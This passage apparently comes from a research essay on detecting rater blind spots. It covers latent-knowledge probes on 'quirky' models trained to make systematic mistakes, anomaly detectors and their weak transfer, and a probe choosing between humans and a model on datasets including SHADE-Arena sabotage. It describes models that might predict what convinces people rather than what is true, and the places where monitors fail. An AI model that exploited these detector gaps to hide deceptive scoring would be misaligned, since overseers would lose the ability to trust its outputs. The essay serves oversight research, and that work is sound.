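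In *Human-AI Complementarity*, showing people the model's explanation, confidence and verdict led them to rely on it too much, while showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. A gap caused by evidence alone would therefore be a better competence signal than one caused by a verdict. Debate between two models can also bring out evidence, though Shi and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that it helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. If the assistant has the same misconception as the raters, there will be no gap.

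### Knowledge already in the language model

A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a large amount of text, including statistics textbooks. It may still represent the fact that a small trial can't show two drugs to be equal, even after raters have taught it to score claims to the contrary highly. If so, a probe on its activations could reveal a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it scores highly.

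To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, the models accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit is one too high. Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

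The best kind of probe predicted the correct answers with an AUROC of 79%, even though the models were giving Bob's wrong answers. Probes trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts reached 87% on her hard questions, and probes trained to follow Bob's mistakes scored 53%, so the best probe recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. It did so on questions harder than any in its training data, and a competence detector needs that kind of transfer. The choice of layer mattered, because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the correct answer.

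The models in this experiment had a large advantage over a reward model, because half of their training taught them the correct answers. A reward model trained on raters' comparisons learns only from the equivalent of Bob's answers. Knowledge of the correct answers would have to come from pretraining, which may not supply it because the text also contains people's misconceptions. Wen and colleagues tried a probe on policies trained in the ordinary way, and it performed close to chance.

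Probes that need no labels can train on questions that people can't answer, but adding those questions made two such methods worse in tests by Mallen and colleagues. Both methods look for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. Each recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but they recovered only 15% and 36% when trained on all the questions.

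Questioning a model is sometimes enough to reveal what it knows. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without ever stating it. Both indirect questioning and methods that read the model's internals recovered the word. The experimenters could confirm this because they had chosen the word, but a developer who asks a model whether lay readers would misjudge a summary has no known answer to check its reply against.

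### Unusual activations

Mechanistic anomaly detection learns what a network's activations look like on trusted cases and flags any case that the network seems to process differently. It does not identify the correct answer in the flagged cases. The hope is that a model works out what is true on easy questions and does something else on hard ones, such as predicting what will convince people.

Mallen and colleagues applied several probes to each question and measured the Mahalanobis distance between the results and those for Alice's easy questions. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 95%. But every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so the detector may have recognised only the name.

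Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 of each kind and tested the detectors on names that were not in their training data. This made detection harder for most tasks, often much harder. None of the many detectors they tried was effective across all models and tasks. The table gives the average AUROC over detectors for four tasks.

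| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86% | 93% |
| Multiplication | 89% | 92% |
| City population | 91% | 49% |
| Sentiment of a review | 49% | 53% |

Llama failed to learn the mistake on some other tasks, which would explain poor detection there, but it did learn the mistake on the two tasks in the bottom rows. The population result is still hard to interpret, because in normal prompts the answer was "yes" to every easy question and "no" to every hard one. The sentiment result does not have this problem. Lay readers' misjudgements of prose are presumably more like the sentiment task than like arithmetic, so the high scores in the top rows are weak evidence that such misjudgements could be detected.

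Johnston and colleagues also report results separately for questions on which the correct answer and the mistaken rule agree. A detector of wrong answers should do no better than chance on these questions, because both answers are right. With Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 83% on them and 79% on questions where the answers differed. It therefore detects that the model is using another rule, even when that rule gives the right answer.

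A reward model trained on human ratings may have no other rule to detect. If it has learned throughout training to predict what raters prefer, it does the same thing when it scores the wrong hospital name as when it scores the crisp claim, so its activations would look normal in both cases.

### From checkable cases to uncheckable ones

Apart from rater behaviour, most of these signals need a set of cases on which someone knew better than the raters. There is some reason for optimism about cases that nobody can check, because raters' attention, working memory and training are limited there in the same way. If long arguments and unfamiliar statistics cause mistakes on summaries that an expert has corrected, they should also cause mistakes on summaries that no expert could correct. Some warnings don't require learning from past cases at all, since three minutes is clearly too short to read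 and judge a 5,000-word story.

A sceptic would reply that a predictor can learn to recognise difficult cases only from cases that someone could check. Suppose experts can check 800 of 1,000 summaries and find that the raters were wrong on 80 of them. Even if a predictor identifies those 80 very well, the raters could be wrong on none or all of the other 200, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. The expert labels can't narrow that range unless visible features predict rater error in the same way in both groups. But the experts could not judge the second group, which is a reason to expect unfamiliar kinds of mistake there.

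The two positions therefore differ on whether a predictor of rater error transfers from checkable cases to uncheckable ones. In a test close to this question, Shi and colleagues trained a probe on 794 questions from six datasets to predict whether human raters or Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, would do better. The probe read Qwen's activations for each question before Qwen answered, and the system then used the answer from whichever was predicted to do better. Two datasets, CulturalBench and SHADE-Arena, were absent from training.

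| Dataset | Qwen alone | People alone | Probe chooses | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, BBEH-Safety | 40.3% | 39.9% | 44.1% | 56.7% |
| Lie detection, Liar's Bench | 36.9% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Emotional conversations, Attune | 41.0% | 46.1% | 45.1% | 62.1% |
| New: cultural facts, CulturalBench | 61.5% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| New: hidden sabotage, SHADE-Arena | 63.8% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 83.8% |

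On both new datasets, the accuracy matches people alone to the decimal, so the probe probably sent all or nearly all questions to people. It found no usable difference between questions the raters could answer and questions they couldn't. On SHADE-Arena, using Qwen every time would have been slightly better. The gains on familiar datasets were small too, so the probe may have learned little that could transfer.

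Written rules did no better. Shi and colleagues took patterns from the study by Xu and colleagues, such as that people are better at spotting emotional manipulation and AI is better at auditing technical steps, and had a language model use them to decide who should answer each question. On average, its choices were 1.1 points less accurate than always using the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that the patterns did not appear to carry over. The AI that answered the questions had also changed between the two studies, which may account for some of the failure.

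Both tests predict whether people will do better than a particular AI, which is harder to predict than whether people will be wrong. Together with the probes of Mallen and colleagues, they suggest that a signal can transfer from easy questions to hard ones within a task but is much less likely to transfer to a new kind of task. Raters' blind spots in a new field look more like a new kind of task than like harder questions within the same one.

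All of these experiments used questions with known answers. Shi and colleagues included a dataset only if at least 90% of its labels were accurate, and Mallen and colleagues explain that such experiments aren't practical where human experts really struggle, because there would be no ground truth to measure progress against. Developers have good reason not to rely on a predictor for uncheckable tasks if it fails on new checkable ones, but even one that succeeds could fail on the uncheckable tasks without anyone noticing.
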